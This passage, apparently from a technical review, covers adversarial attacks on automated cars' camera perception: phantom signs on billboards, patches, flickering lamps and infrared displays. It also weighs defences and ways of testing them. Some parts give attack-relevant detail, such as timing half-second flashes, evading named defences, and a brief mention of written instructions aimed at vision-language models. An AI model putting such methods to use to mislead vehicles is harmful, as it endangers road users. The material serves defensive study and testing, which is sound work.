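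The slow driving probably also made it harder to hide the sign from the car. At 5 mph, a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres and has many chances to store the sign. At 50 km/h it takes less than four seconds. The 6.67% is good evidence that patterns from research papers often fail on production cars, but they may succeed more often at road speed. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported an earlier test in which altered speed limit signs consistently fooled one commercial car in real driving.

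### Tests in which the vehicle reacts

In a closed-loop test, the vehicle acts on what its camera records, and its movement changes what the camera records next. Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri (*RACF*, 2026) ran such tests indoors with a Quanser QCar 2, a small research car. After the car detected a stop sign, they introduced a physical patch that made its detector lose the sign, and varied how long the patch stayed.

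| Duration of patch | Frames in which the car lost the sign | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 7–8 | 50% |
| 1 s | 15–16 | 90% |
| 3 s | 48–58 | 100% |

A run counted as safe only if the car braked and stopped at an acceptable distance, so late braking was a failure. The results show that half a second of missed detection just before the car should brake can be enough to cause a failure. They don't establish a threshold for full-sized cars. The team's recorded drives with this vehicle were at 1 to 2 metres a second, so it travelled a metre or less in half a second.

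In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) projected false lane lines onto the track of a small Yahboom robot in ten trials. The robot's steering command differed from its average in normal drives by 0.27. Attacks that only delayed or dropped frames produced a difference of less than 0.1, so the false lines probably had a real effect. Overwriting the steering command in software produced a difference of 0.72.

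This robot had little protection against errors because it converted each image from its single camera directly into a steering target, with no other sensor to check the result. The software also discarded the top half of every frame, so a billboard above the horizon would have had no effect, but light on the road could still mislead it.

*Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) found that errors had to persist to stop a car in the CARLA simulator. Pedestrians wore T-shirts showing a picture of a red flower with a stop-sign pattern hidden in it. One pedestrian never made the car stop in ten runs. Two pedestrians who each wore half of a larger picture also failed when they stood still, but when they walked along at about the car's speed, it stopped in up to 50% of runs. The picture had also worked when it replaced the face of a normal stop sign, so both its size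 and its time in view mattered.

### What changes when the sign is on a screen

Most of these experiments used printed patterns or simulated ones that never changed. A screen can show a false sign briefly, which may be enough to make a car stop. *AdROD* (2026) describes a simulated car that processes 20 frames a second and begins to stop after detecting a stop sign in three frames within a short period, two of them consecutive. A half-second display spans ten frames. If frames were independent and all ten fell within that period, a picture detected as a stop sign in 70% of frames would trigger a stop 99% of the time, and one detected in 30% of frames would do so 46% of the time.

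The same rule makes it harder to hide a real sign. If a patch hides the sign in 70% of frames, the car still detects it in the other 30%, which gives it a 46% chance of confirming the sign in each half-second. The chance that the car fails to confirm the sign within two seconds is less than 9%.

Hiding a sign is even harder with a roadside screen, which usually has to disturb the detector from beside the sign. Chahe and colleagues did this with a small LCD in 18% to 40% of frames. Any gap caused by flicker, glare or a change of picture gives the detector another chance to recognize the real sign. A screen showing a false sign may need to fool the detector for only half a second.

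That half-second has to come at the right time. Suppose a car at 50 km/h can detect the picture from 40 metres and needs 16 metres to stop. It covers the 24 metres between those points in 1.7 seconds. If an advertisement repeats every ten seconds with one half-second flash, only about 12% of passing cars would be within that stretch for the whole flash. This could still affect many cars on a busy road, but an attacker who wanted to stop a particular car would need to time the display. A screen on the vehicle ahead stays in view for longer, as the walking pedestrians did in CARLA.

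A detector can also recognise a false sign too late to affect the car. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, a simulated car stopped for a new type of computed picture in all ten runs but never for pictures made with older methods. The detector recognised the new picture from up to 30 metres away, but an older one only from about 15 metres.

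Repeating the display gives the car more chances to detect it. The overall chance of detection rises less than it would if each showing were independent, because a detector that misses a picture once will often miss it again. Between flashes, Apollo's tracker would drop the sign after six missed frames, or 0.3 seconds at 20 frames a second, while a car with sign memory could keep the sign until the car passed its stored location. All three speed-limit systems in the production-car tests displayed a new limit only once the car was passing the sign, so a driver might see a false limit after the screen had already gone back to the advertisement.

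Of these experiments, the parked-car memory test comes closest to testing a production car with a briefly displayed image, because the sign appeared for as little as one second. However, the test used a real sign and recorded what the car displayed, not whether it braked. It is still more relevant to phantoms on screens than the finding that patches on stop signs caused no violations, because that finding concerned hiding a sign, while the television that stopped a Tesla showed a false one.

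### Unneeded braking and missed signs

The harm from unneeded braking depends mainly on the vehicle behind. Suppose two cars travel at 50 km/h, both can brake at 6 m/s², and the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react when the first car brakes for a phantom. With a two-second gap, the second car stops about seven metres behind the first. With a one-second gap, it hits the first car at a relative speed of about 32 km/h.

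A missed stop sign is dangerous if someone is crossing. If traffic blocks the car's path 5% of the time, 19 out of 20 missed signs cause no collision. But the twentieth can cause a collision with a pedestrian or a side impact at 50 km/h, where a car's occupants have little bodywork to protect them. A missed sign at a busy junction is probably worse than an unneeded stop on a quiet street, though an unneeded stop on a fast, crowded road could be worse.

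A human driver also protects better against a missed sign than against braking for a phantom. An attentive driver can see the real sign for several seconds and brake without the car's help. When the car brakes for a phantom, it loses about two-thirds of its speed before a driver with a 1.5-second reaction time can respond.

These comparisons are calculations, not accident data. The studies of production cars list rear-end and junction collisions as possible consequences of fooled sign recognition but did not measure how often either would happen.

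### How much difference lidar makes

Lidar is more useful against phantom pedestrians than against phantom road signs, and the same difference applies when an attacker hides a real object.

| Camera error | What lidar can add |
|---|---|
| False pedestrian on a screen | A flat surface where the camera reports a person |
| Hidden pedestrian | A solid body in the car's path, even without a label |
| False stop sign on a screen | The size and position of the panel, but not whether the sign is official |
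| Hidden stop sign | A panel on a post, but usually not what it means |

A camera-only car lacks these checks, and a lidar helps only if the software uses it for the decision in question. The QCar 2 had a lidar, but a patch still disrupted its braking when the team's added defence was off. Tsai and colleagues found that they could not simply replace the camera's distance with the lidar's, because the two sensors often measured different parts of the scene. In production cars, sign recognition may depend on the camera even when the car has other sensors. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* checked the websites and manuals of 13 leading brands that offer this feature in the US, and for 12 of them found no mention of any source other than the camera.

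## Which defences work, and against what?

A car that reads road signs by camera alone has to recognise a false sign from the picture. Engineers can add software that examines the picture more closely, change the camera, check what the camera detects against other information, or protect the screen. The best-documented tests of these defences used projected signs, lamps, infrared displays and simulated images, not LED billboards.

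### Checking whether a sign is real

In 2020, Nassi and colleagues proposed GhostBusters, a software defence against the phantoms that had fooled the Tesla and the Mobileye. When an object detector finds a road sign, GhostBusters cuts the sign and its surroundings out of the frame and passes them to four small neural networks:

- The light network receives the highest of the red, green and blue values at each pixel. At night, a phantom usually looks brighter than a painted sign.
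- The surface network receives the sign in full colour and checks for textures such as bricks or leaves.
- The context network receives the surroundings with the sign blanked out and judges whether a sign belongs there.
- The depth network receives a map of how far each part of the picture has moved since the previous frame, which gives clues to distance.

A fifth network uses the internal values of the other four to classify the sign as real or phantom. Nassi and colleagues trained the four networks separately because they expected a single network to rely mostly on brightness and so miss phantoms of normal brightness.

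The dataset consisted of dashcam images of real signs on city streets at night and of phantoms, which are signs projected onto surfaces, in this case nine of them. On the test images, GhostBusters identified 99.4% of the phantoms without rejecting a real sign. A single network identified 97.6%, also without rejecting a real sign, so it missed four times as many phantoms. Adding GhostBusters to seven existing sign detectors cut the phantoms' average success rate from about 90% to less than 1%. GhostBusters took 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a desktop graphics card, so it should add little delay.

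The false positive rate of zero partly reflects the decision threshold, which Nassi and colleagues chose because it produced no false positives. The test set contained 5,108 images of real signs and phantoms. If half showed real signs and the images were independent, a true false positive rate of up to about 3 ÷ 2,554, or one in 850, would be consistent with the result at 95% confidence. But neighbouring dashcam frames are not independent. If each real sign appeared in ten images, there were only about 255 signs, and the limit rises to about one in 85.

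Even a small error rate matters because real signs vastly outnumber phantoms. If a car passes 100,000 real signs for every phantom, an error rate of one in 850 would make it reject nearly 120 real signs for each phantom it catches.

The team also tested GhostBusters against an attacker who knows how it works, using eight white-box methods of altering images to evade it. The combined system beat the individual networks by an average of more than 50% in accuracy. They say this is because an attacker has to get past all four networks at once, and someone with a projector controls the projected pixels but not the surface or the surroundings.

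That explanation is weaker for a screen. No bricks or leaves show through the image on an LED panel, and its operator can dim it to match nearby signs. A large billboard also lets the attacker choose the sign's surroundings. An advertisement could show a stop sign on a post beside a road, and the context network would then evaluate that scenery. The depth network might detect that the whole scene moves as one flat surface, but Nassi and colleagues acknowledge that flat objects such as road signs are an exception for this network, and they rely on the other three networks for those.

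### Ignoring the contents of a billboard

People ignore a stop sign in an advertisement because they recognise the advertisement. Software could imitate this by finding billboards, bus-shelter panels and screens on vehicles, and discarding any road sign detected inside them. A stricter version would blank out those areas before the detector runs, which would also remove written instructions aimed at a vision-language model and patches that distort the detection of objects elsewhere, like those on Chahe and colleagues' small LCD. Nobody seems to have published a road test of either version.

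The stricter version could be dangerous because blanking a bus shelter's whole advertising panel would also erase a real pedestrian standing in front of it. To avoid this, the software would have to trace the person's outline before deciding which pixels to ignore. Discarding only road signs avoids the problem but does not stop phantom pedestrians or most computed patches.

Genuine electronic road signs are harder to handle because the filter would need to exempt them, perhaps by their shape, their position above the lane or an entry in a map. An attacker could then make a monitor look like an exempt sign by showing a number inside a ring of bright dots on a black background. The filter would also let through a false speed limit on a hacked motorway sign. A light-based check such as GhostBusters' might instead reject a genuine electronic sign because it glows.

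### Removing stripes

GhostBuster, which is unrelated to GhostBusters, is Guo and colleagues' defence against their own GhostStripe attack. In that attack, a flickering lamp puts coloured stripes across a real sign in the camera's image.

The software examines colour separately from brightness. It compares each row of the sign's image with the next and looks for places where the colour changes in the same direction across the whole row, as it does at the edge of a stripe. If such rows make up more than 10% of the image's height, it treats the sign as compromised. It ignores the top and bottom fifths of the results because some signs have long horizontal borders there.

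On images from the road tests, this method flagged 95.9% of the striped signs and 1.5% of the clean ones. A neural network trained for the same task scored perfectly on simulated stripes but caught only 73.8% of the real ones. This is another reason not to rely on a defence tested only in simulation.

A second network then restores the sign's normal appearance, with partial success. After restoration, the classifier correctly read 70.8% of the images it had previously misread. It also still read every clean image correctly, so an unnecessary repair does little harm. But when Guo and colleagues applied the full defence to their recorded drives, the classifier still made at least one error in about 94% of them. In nearly half of the drives, it misread at least a fifth of the frames.

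Detection and restoration together took 24.4 milliseconds on a type of computer used in automated vehicles, less than the 33 milliseconds between frames at 30 frames a second. Guo and colleagues suggest warning the driver and using the restored sign until the driver takes over. The warning should depend on more than one frame, because with a false alarm rate of 1.5% per frame, a clean sign in view for three seconds would trigger at least one alarm about 74% of the time if false alarms were independent between frames.

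An attacker who knew the method could soften the borders between colours or use stripes that differ only in brightness. Softer stripes would probably mislead the classifier less, but Guo and colleagues do not report testing this. They say the defence is mainly useful against stripes. It would not identify a phantom on a billboard, and it could miss the dark bands from an ordinary flickering panel, because those bands are mostly changes in brightness.

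Changing the camera is a more direct solution. A global shutter exposes every row at once, so the lamp cannot produce stripes, although a pulsed panel may still be dark for a whole frame. Exposing the rows in a random order would scatter the pattern. Guo and colleagues note that both changes would add costs for manufacturers and may not suit every vehicle.

### Filtering infrared light

A filter that blocks near-infrared light is the most clearly effective of these defences, but it only stops attacks that use near-infrared light. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* tested the same sensor with and without such a filter while a spinning infrared display stood in front of a stop sign. Two classifiers misread every image taken without the filter but correctly read every image taken with it, at an average confidence of about 93%.

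The filter can make a camera less useful in low light and may be impractical to fit to cars already on the road. The same researchers therefore wrote software to find the display's magenta edge. It searches for saturated areas surrounded by more bright red and blue pixels than green ones.

The detection rule raised only two false alarms in about 27,000 harmless images. Its detection rate ranged from 55% for a 20-centimetre display to 99% for a larger one in front of a stop sign at night. Other sensors may record infrared as red or purple, so the rule would need adjusting for each sensor. An attacker can avoid both the rule and the filter by using visible light, as the researchers' red, green and blue version does. An ordinary billboard also emits visible light, which the filter is designed to let through.

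### Rejecting an inconsistent exposure

Domeke and colleagues propose a defence against FLASH, their pulsed-lamp attack on cameras that merge long and short exposures. Before the merge, the software compares each exposure's brightness with a clean or recent reference. If an exposure differs too much, the software drops it or gives it almost no weight, and builds the frame from the others.

The test covered 756 simulated night-time cases, each with three exposures and extra light in the long one. The software rejected the altered exposure every time and never rejected a clean one. The median error in the final picture's brightness fell from 60.46% to 12.60%. However, the extra light was always in the same exposure, which makes a perfect score easier to achieve. A car also never has a clean copy of the scene to compare with, so it would have to rely on recent frames, which headlights and tunnels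 can make misleading.

The prototype also added a median delay of 109 milliseconds per frame, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.5 metres, though Domeke and colleagues had not optimised it for speed. An informed attacker could try to alter two exposures at once, since the software rejects at most one.

Ordinary LEDs could also trigger this defence. If a large billboard's pulse fell within only one exposure, the software might discard that exposure as suspicious, and the camera system would miss any genuine LED road sign that no other exposure had caught. Domeke and colleagues suggest slightly randomising the camera's timing instead, which would make it harder for a lamp to hit the same exposure repeatedly, but they did not test this.

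### What depth can add

Lidar can help distinguish a real road sign from one shown on a screen by measuring the area around the sign. Shape alone is not enough, because both are flat. Just past the edge of a stop sign on a post, the next lidar point may be many metres farther away, whereas the panel around a stop sign in an advertisement is at the same distance as the sign. A lidar with beams 0.1 degrees apart would place about ten points across a 75-centimetre sign at 40 metres, which should be enough to find the edge. This check fails if the attacker's screen is the size of a sign, and it could also reject real signs fixed to walls or larger boards.

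A vehicle can also use its distance from a sign to check the sign's size. If a sign appears 15 pixels wide from 20 metres away, and the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixel widths, the sign is 30 centimetres across, which is too small for a normal stop sign. An attacker with a full-sized billboard can avoid this by showing a larger sign.

Lidar also records how strongly a surface returns its beam. Painted road signs usually have reflective faces that send light back towards its source, which ordinary screens lack. This difference could help tell the two apart, but genuine electronic signs would also fail the check, and an attacker could put reflective film around a small screen.

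In *MobilBye* (2019), a study of attacks on the cameras of driver assistance systems, Nassi and colleagues suggest making road signs three-dimensional so that a flat copy would stand out. That would defeat projected signs and flat screens, but road authorities would have to replace their signs. The researchers add that an attacker could build a three-dimensional counterfeit, but would have to go to the site and leave it there.

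### Maps and signed road signs

A map can help with both false and missed signs. If the camera reports a stop sign where the map has none, the car can treat the detection as suspect. If the map contains a stop sign that the camera has missed, the car can stop anyway. Guo and colleagues point out that labelling every sign and keeping the map current is expensive, and that roadworks and special events change signs without notice. For an electronic speed limit, a map can confirm that the sign exists but not what it should currently show.

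Nassi and colleagues propose a shared database that other drivers' cars update. The database could spread errors as well as correct them. If a billboard fooled 50 cars in the same place, their reports would make the false sign look well established. *MobilBye* also notes that an attacker could undermine checks against such a database by falsifying the car's GPS position.

Nassi and colleagues favour putting a QR code on each road sign, containing the sign's type, its coordinates and a digital signature. The road authority creates the signature with a secret key, and the car checks it with a public one. An attacker cannot create a valid code without the secret key, and a copied code would contain the wrong coordinates if shown elsewhere, though it might still work on a screen close to the original sign. They also suggest that cars reject all signs without codes, but then someone could make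 a car ignore a genuine sign by covering its code.

Reading the code in time would be difficult. A 64-byte signature and a short message need a code about 37 squares wide. If the camera needs two pixels per square and has a focal length of 1,200 pixel widths, it could read a 30-centimetre code only from within five metres. Even a 75-centimetre code would be readable only from within about 12 metres, less than the 16 metres a car needs to stop from 50 km/h when braking hard.

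Radio messages would avoid this limit. Nassi and colleagues suggest that signs could transmit their content to cars, while cameras would still be used to detect obstacles such as pedestrians. They say on their project page that communication systems would reduce the opportunities for phantom attacks but not eliminate them. For example, a pedestrian may carry no transmitter, so a car could not dismiss an apparent pedestrian as a phantom just because it had received no message.

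When its sources disagree, a car could brake gently as a compromise between ignoring the camera and stopping hard. If the car slows from 50 km/h at 2 m/s², a driver following one second behind, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, can stop safely by braking at 6 m/s². But the first car needs 48 metres to stop, so gentle braking works only if the car detects the sign early.

### Checking for consistency over time

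Real signs do not usually appear in mid-air and vanish half a second later. Software could therefore treat a sign as suspect if it first appears at close range, unless a passing lorry had been blocking the view. An attacker could respond by displaying the sign for longer, but people would then have more time to notice it. Electronic signs would again need an exemption because they can change while a car approaches.

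Guo and colleagues tested a different check, which measures how much the classifier's answers vary over 45 frames. Its measure is entropy:

*H* = −Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *p<sub>k</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *p<sub>k</sub>*

Here *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of frames in which the classifier gives answer *k*. If all 45 answers agree, *H* is 0. If the classifier answers "stop" for 36 frames and "priority road" for nine, *H* is about 0.72. The software raises an alarm when *H* exceeds a threshold.

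When the threshold was set so that fewer than 0.2% of clean sequences caused false alarms, the version of GhostStripe with a sensor on the car escaped detection in 73.3% of cases, and the version without one escaped in 55.6% at about the same setting. Allowing false alarms in 5.3% of clean sequences cut the first version's escape rate to 30.3%, but frequent false alarms would annoy drivers and could teach them to ignore warnings.

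The check works better against unstable attacks than steady ones. A phantom that the classifier labels "stop" in every frame has an entropy of 0, the same as a perfectly recognised real sign. Comparing several cameras can also fail, because they may all record the same false sign. It is more useful against GhostStripe, which targets the timing of one camera. But Guo and colleagues warn that some systems give one camera priority, so the attacker can target that one.

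### Protecting the screen

Securing a billboard could protect every car that passes it, whatever software the car uses. The hijackings suggest some basic measures, such as locking the equipment, replacing default passwords and keeping the controls off the public internet. Operators could also require a second person to approve each new advertisement, which would make it harder for a single technician, or someone with a stolen password, to change the display.

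Digital signatures would add protection if an intruder got into the network. The billboard's owner would sign each approved file, and the media player would refuse any file that had changed after signing. In the Egyptian case, where the ministry blamed a compromised content distributor, signatures would have helped only if the owner, not the distributor, held the signing key. They cannot stop someone from replacing the player or plugging another computer into the panel.

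A malicious advertisement could still pass through the normal approval process. In a 30-second video at 30 frames a second, a stop sign shown for half a second fills 15 of the 900 frames, so a human reviewer could easily miss it. Software could run several sign and pedestrian detectors on every frame, at the sizes and distances at which cars would record it. This might also catch some computed patterns, because an attacker who does not know which detection model a car uses needs a pattern that works on many models, and such a pattern is more likely to fool the reviewer's detectors too.

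An attacker who knew which detectors the reviewer used could optimise a pattern to fool cars but not those detectors, so that it passes review. Automated review would also flag harmless material, such as the school-bus safety poster that made a Tesla stop. The operator could ask the advertiser to change the shape of a pictured sign or draw a line through it, then test the revised picture.

A simpler measure is to make the controller hold each picture for a minimum time. An eight-second minimum would prevent half-second flashes. A car at 50 km/h travels 111 metres in that time, so most attackers would have to use one picture for the whole approach. Some operators would resist the minimum because it would rule out ordinary video advertisements.

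None of these measures applies to a monitor that the attacker owns. Protecting commercial screens would prevent attackers from using the largest and brightest displays, but cars would still need their own defences.

### Tested and untested combinations

In this table, "untested" means that the studies behind the defence report no measurement of that combination.

| Defence | Legible content | Fixed patterns | Changing patterns | Flicker and pulsed light |
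|---|---|---|---|---|
| GhostBusters | Caught 99.4% of signs projected at night; untested on screens | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Ignoring billboard areas | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| GhostBuster | Untested | Untested | Untested | Flagged 95.9% of signs striped by a lamp; prevented all errors in 5.8% of drives |
| Infrared filter | Untested | Removed all errors caused by an infrared display; untested on visible screens | Untested | Untested |
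| Exposure rejection | Untested | Untested | Untested | Rejected the altered exposure in all 756 simulated cases |
| Depth sensors | Radar and ultrasonic sensors did not stop a Tesla from braking for a projected pedestrian; no controlled lidar test | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Maps | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Signed or three-dimensional road signs | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
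| Entropy check over 45 frames | Untested | Untested | Untested | Missed 55.6% to 73.3% of lamp attacks at a false alarm rate of about 0.2% |
| Screen security and advertisement review | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

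## How should a vision system be tested against screens?

A carmaker can test a camera system in simulation, in front of a monitor in a laboratory, or on a closed track with a real LED panel. *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (2021) describes test benches by rating each element as simulated, emulated (imitated by other equipment) or real. For an attack from a billboard, such a rating might look like this:

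| Element | Simulation | Monitor in a laboratory | Track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billboard's light | Simulated | Emulated | Real |
| Daylight | Simulated | Emulated | Real, but hard to control |
| Camera and image processing | Simulated | Real, sometimes with a different lens | Real |
| Car's movement | Simulated | Simulated | Real |

Simulation is the cheapest method and puts nobody at risk. It suits a first search for the distances, speeds and durations at which a picture might cause trouble. Its results depend on how well the software imitates the panel and the camera. The CARLA tests of billboard patches, for example, left out the LED grid, flicker and glare.

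In *Test Method for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Camera-based Object Detection Algorithms*, Reway, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020) propose a way to measure such omissions. They built one scenario on a proving ground, reproduced it in two simulators, and ran the real and simulated videos through the same production object detector. They did this for day, night, fog and rain. A team could repeat the comparison with an LED panel in the scene to learn whether the detector makes the same mistakes in simulation as in reality. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) compare four test methods, from software alone to real driving. They use one small vehicle and its digital copy throughout, so that differences between vehicles don't distort the comparison.

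Engineers can also feed video straight into the car's computer, bypassing the lens and sensor. Production software tends to reject this video. According to NI's *Closing a Critical Coverage Gap in ADAS/AD Camera Validation* (2023), the computer checks the sensor's frame counters and settings, and hands control back to the driver if they look wrong. Many laboratories therefore switch these checks off, so the software they test differs from the software in customers' cars. NI sells equipment that imitates the sensor well enough to pass the checks. Even with this equipment, engineers have to model how the panel's light affects the lens and sensor.

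A track test with a real panel includes the panel's pulses, the windscreen, the production software and the brakes. But it is slow, because clouds change the daylight between runs and each run needs a driver ready to intervene. The results also apply only to the make of panel tested, because another may pulse differently.

### Playing a road to a camera

Engineers have for years tested driver-assistance systems on benches with monitors. *Multisensory Testing Framework for Advanced Driver Assistant Systems* (2021) describes one in which an aluminium frame holds a Mobileye 660 in front of a monitor that fills the camera's field of view. The monitor plays scenes from the CARLA simulator, while a computer sends the camera the speed and indicator signals it would receive in a car.

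In one experiment, a looped video of a road with two speed limit signs produced 408 sign detections in half an hour. The experimenters were checking the test bench's clock, so they did not report a detection rate. The clock drifted by about one millisecond a minute, which would add up to roughly one camera frame over the half-hour. After they corrected the drift, the clock's error stayed below three milliseconds, which is accurate enough to time a phantom image shown for half a second.

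In another experiment, the camera's lane measurements steered the simulated car, and the monitor showed the resulting view. The car stayed in its lane up to about 50 km/h but swung from side to side at higher speeds, probably because the camera sent lane measurements only every 60 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 0.8 metres in that time. A team that saw a car swerve on this bench during an attack would first have to rule out the bench itself as the cause. *A HiL Test Bench for Monocular Vision Sensors* (2019) describes a similar closed loop for automatic emergency braking, which projects the scene onto a 120-degree curved screen.

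Everything on these benches is a picture on a screen, so a genuine stop sign and a phantom one reach the camera as the same kind of light from the same flat surface. A bench can test whether a detector recognises a small sign inside an advertisement, but not whether a defence can tell a screen from painted metal. GhostBusters, which checks for unusual brightness and surface texture, might reject every sign on the bench.

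### What the monitor does to the result

The monitor's brightness changes the camera's exposure. White areas of the sunlit billboard in the earlier example reach about 6,800 cd/m², including reflected daylight, while an ordinary monitor reaches perhaps 400. A camera that compensates only with exposure time would expose 17 times as long, say 8.5 milliseconds instead of the 0.5 it would use on the road. The longer exposure would cover more than a full cycle of a panel pulsing 200 times a second, so the dark gaps between pulses would disappear from the image.

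Light leaking through the monitor's black areas reduces contrast in dark scenes. Suppose a bench shows a billboard of 300 cd/m² beside a road of 1 cd/m², with both scaled up so that the billboard matches the monitor's peak of 400 cd/m². If the monitor leaks 0.4 cd/m², a kerb that should be half as bright as the road appears 62% as bright. Reflections in the monitor reduce contrast further, so dSPACE, another supplier of test equipment, puts its camera and monitor in a closed, dark box. The box also accepts different lenses, because a lens focused on the distant road may blur a monitor less than a metre away. However, changing the lens removes the car's own optics from the test.

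The refresh rate of a monitor limits what the monitor can imitate. *Multisensory Testing Framework for Advanced Driver Assistant Systems* recommends a refresh rate of at least twice the camera's frame rate and considers 60 Hz sufficient for the Mobileye. A 60 Hz monitor holds each image for nearly 17 milliseconds, during which the example panel pulses more than three times. Engineers could draw dark bands into the images, but would need to know when the camera exposes each row.

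The pixel grid causes two problems. First, the monitor is too coarse to reproduce an LED panel. In the earlier example, the billboard's LEDs are 0.6 camera pixels apart at 20 metres. If each LED is shown as one bright and one dark monitor pixel, the monitor must be 6,400 pixels wide to fill a 1,920-pixel camera frame. A 4K monitor is 3,840 pixels wide, which is enough only for panels closer than 12 metres.

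The monitor's grid can also create moiré bands. *Video Demoireing using Focused-Defocused Dual-Camera System* (2025) uses a second, deliberately defocused camera to help remove them. A test team could similarly film the monitor slightly out of focus. If a detector's error disappears along with the bands, the monitor may have caused it, although defocusing also removes real detail. *The Perceptual Cost of Passthrough* (2026), a study of headset cameras that film phones and monitors, recommends measuring these effects separately for each set-up.

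A laboratory can avoid many of these problems by testing the screen itself instead of using it to display a road scene. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) did something similar for image classifiers, with a large screen, two ceiling lamps and an adjustable camera in a dark room. For billboards, the screen could be a piece of real LED panel with its own controller. A panel with LEDs 2.5 mm apart, viewed from five metres, has the same spacing in the camera image as one with LEDs 10 mm apart, viewed from 20 metres. A bright lamp could stand in for the sun. The camera would then record real LED pulses and reflections, though the test would not include a moving road.

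### Cutting down the test matrix

A full test would vary at least nine things. The levels below are examples.

| Variable | Levels | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Peak luminance | 150, 300, 700 and 6,000 cd/m² | 4 |
| Daylight on the screen | 10, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 lux | 4 |
| Refresh rate | 200, 1,000 and 3,840 Hz | 3 |
| Exposure time | 0.5, 5 and 11 ms | 3 |
| Distance | 10, 20, 30, 40 and 60 m | 5 |
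| Viewing angle | Ahead, at the roadside, far to the side | 3 |
| Speed | 30, 50 and 80 km/h | 3 |
| Content | Ordinary advertisement, phantom, written instruction, computed patch | 4 |
| Duration | Half a second, two seconds, whole approach | 3 |

The first five variables alone give 720 combinations. Testing each combination 300 times takes 216,000 runs, which at two minutes a run would fill 900 eight-hour days on a track. All nine variables give 77,760 combinations and would need more than 23 million runs.

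Most of the 720 combinations do not need separate tests. A moving car passes through all five distances in one approach, which leaves 144. A production camera sets its own exposure, so the team should record the exposure rather than try to control it, which leaves 48.

The contrast formula rules out more combinations. If the panel reflects 5% of the daylight, four of the 16 pairs of luminance and daylight, all in full sun, have a contrast below 2 to 1. The team could test the best of these and drop the other three. Refresh rate matters mainly when the panel is dimmed and the exposure is short, which here means the three lower luminances at 1,000 and 10,000 lux. At night, or with the panel at full brightness, one refresh rate should be enough. That leaves 18 combinations with varied refresh rates and seven without, or 25 in all. A few runs at the discarded settings would check whether this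 reasoning holds for the car being tested.

Testers can take other shortcuts with cameras in the laboratory, but flicker makes some of them unreliable. For *SNAP* (2025), a collection of 37,558 photographs, recording every camera setting under one lighting condition took 40 to 60 minutes. Many combinations of shutter speed, aperture and sensitivity let in the same amount of light or give the same exposure value, so a tester might save time by using only one combination from each matching group. With a pulsed panel, the combinations in a group are not equivalent, because a short exposure can miss a pulse that a long one catches. *Reproducible Evaluation of Camera Auto-Exposure Methods in the Field* (Gamache, Fortin and colleagues, 2025) uses images taken at several exposures to compute what the camera would have recorded at any other, with an error below 1.78%. This method could replace many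 drives past a poster, but it would be unreliable for a pulsed panel because each source image would catch a different part of the cycle.

### Searching for the worst case

The remaining variables are better suited to a search than to a grid of every combination. In *Prescan Extension Testing of an ADAS Camera*, Bartholomew, Guenther and colleagues (2023) first drove towards stationary dummy vehicles and pedestrians on a track to establish the normal range of a Mobileye 6 camera's reactions. They then varied the dummies, rain and atmosphere on a monitor bench, and picked out scenes in which the camera reacted late or not at all. These scenes became candidates for further track tests. The study did not involve attacks, but the same sequence would suit tests of them.

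A search for the worst screen would need a graded measure, such as the detector's confidence or the longest run of false detections. If the team recorded only whether the car braked, nearly every early result would be "no", and it couldn't tell which conditions came closer to causing braking. The team would start from many random conditions, vary the most harmful ones slightly, keep the changes that made them more harmful, and repeat. It would then test the worst few on the track, along with some that appeared harmless on the bench, in case the bench results were wrong.

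Ten track runs of each of the 25 combinations, followed by 300 runs of each of the worst three, would take 1,150 runs. Ten runs have an 89% chance of revealing a failure that occurs in 20% of runs, but only a 40% chance for one that occurs in 5%. The 300 runs must not include the first ten, because a condition chosen for its bad results was probably unlucky in those runs, and counting them would exaggerate its failure rate.

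The tests also need controls. The car should drive past the screen switched off and past the same advertisement without the added image, to check whether the screen itself is causing the braking. It should also drive towards a genuine stop sign, because a car with its sign recognition switched off would pass every phantom test. Nguyen and colleagues turned on the projector five seconds into each 13-second robot run, so they could compare normal driving with driving under attack. On a production car, the team would also have to prevent signs stored in the car's memory from affecting later runs.

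### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose a car passes the screen 300 times and never brakes for the phantom. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3 / *n*

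For 300 clean runs, the bound is about 1%. A single failure raises it to about 1.6%, and the team would then need 473 runs in total, with no second failure, to get back to 1%. To bound all 25 combinations at once with 95% confidence, it would need about 620 clean runs of each, because the chance that at least one bound is wrong grows with the number of bounds.

A bound of one per cent is too high to be reassuring on a busy road. If 20,000 cars of the tested type passed a billboard each day, up to 200 could brake for the phantom. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million clean runs.

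It is also easy to count results that aren't independent. Three hundred frames are only ten seconds of video from one run. Even 300 separate drives may have the same afternoon light and screen position. If a team made those drives in ten sessions, and every drive within a session was bound to turn out the same way, it would have only ten independent results and the upper bound would be 26%.

The most serious limit is that the bound applies only to conditions drawn in the same way as in the test. If an attack always works in one of the 720 combinations and never in the others, a team that picks a combination at random for each run has a 66% chance of seeing no failure in 300 runs. The team would then correctly report a failure rate below about 1%, since the average is 0.14%, but an attacker who finds the one combination would succeed every time.

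Daylight and traffic vary without regard to the attacker's wishes, but the attacker chooses the screen's content, brightness, position and timing. The relevant risk is therefore

*R* = max<sub>*s*</sub> E<sub>*e*</sub>[ *F*(*s*, *e*) ]

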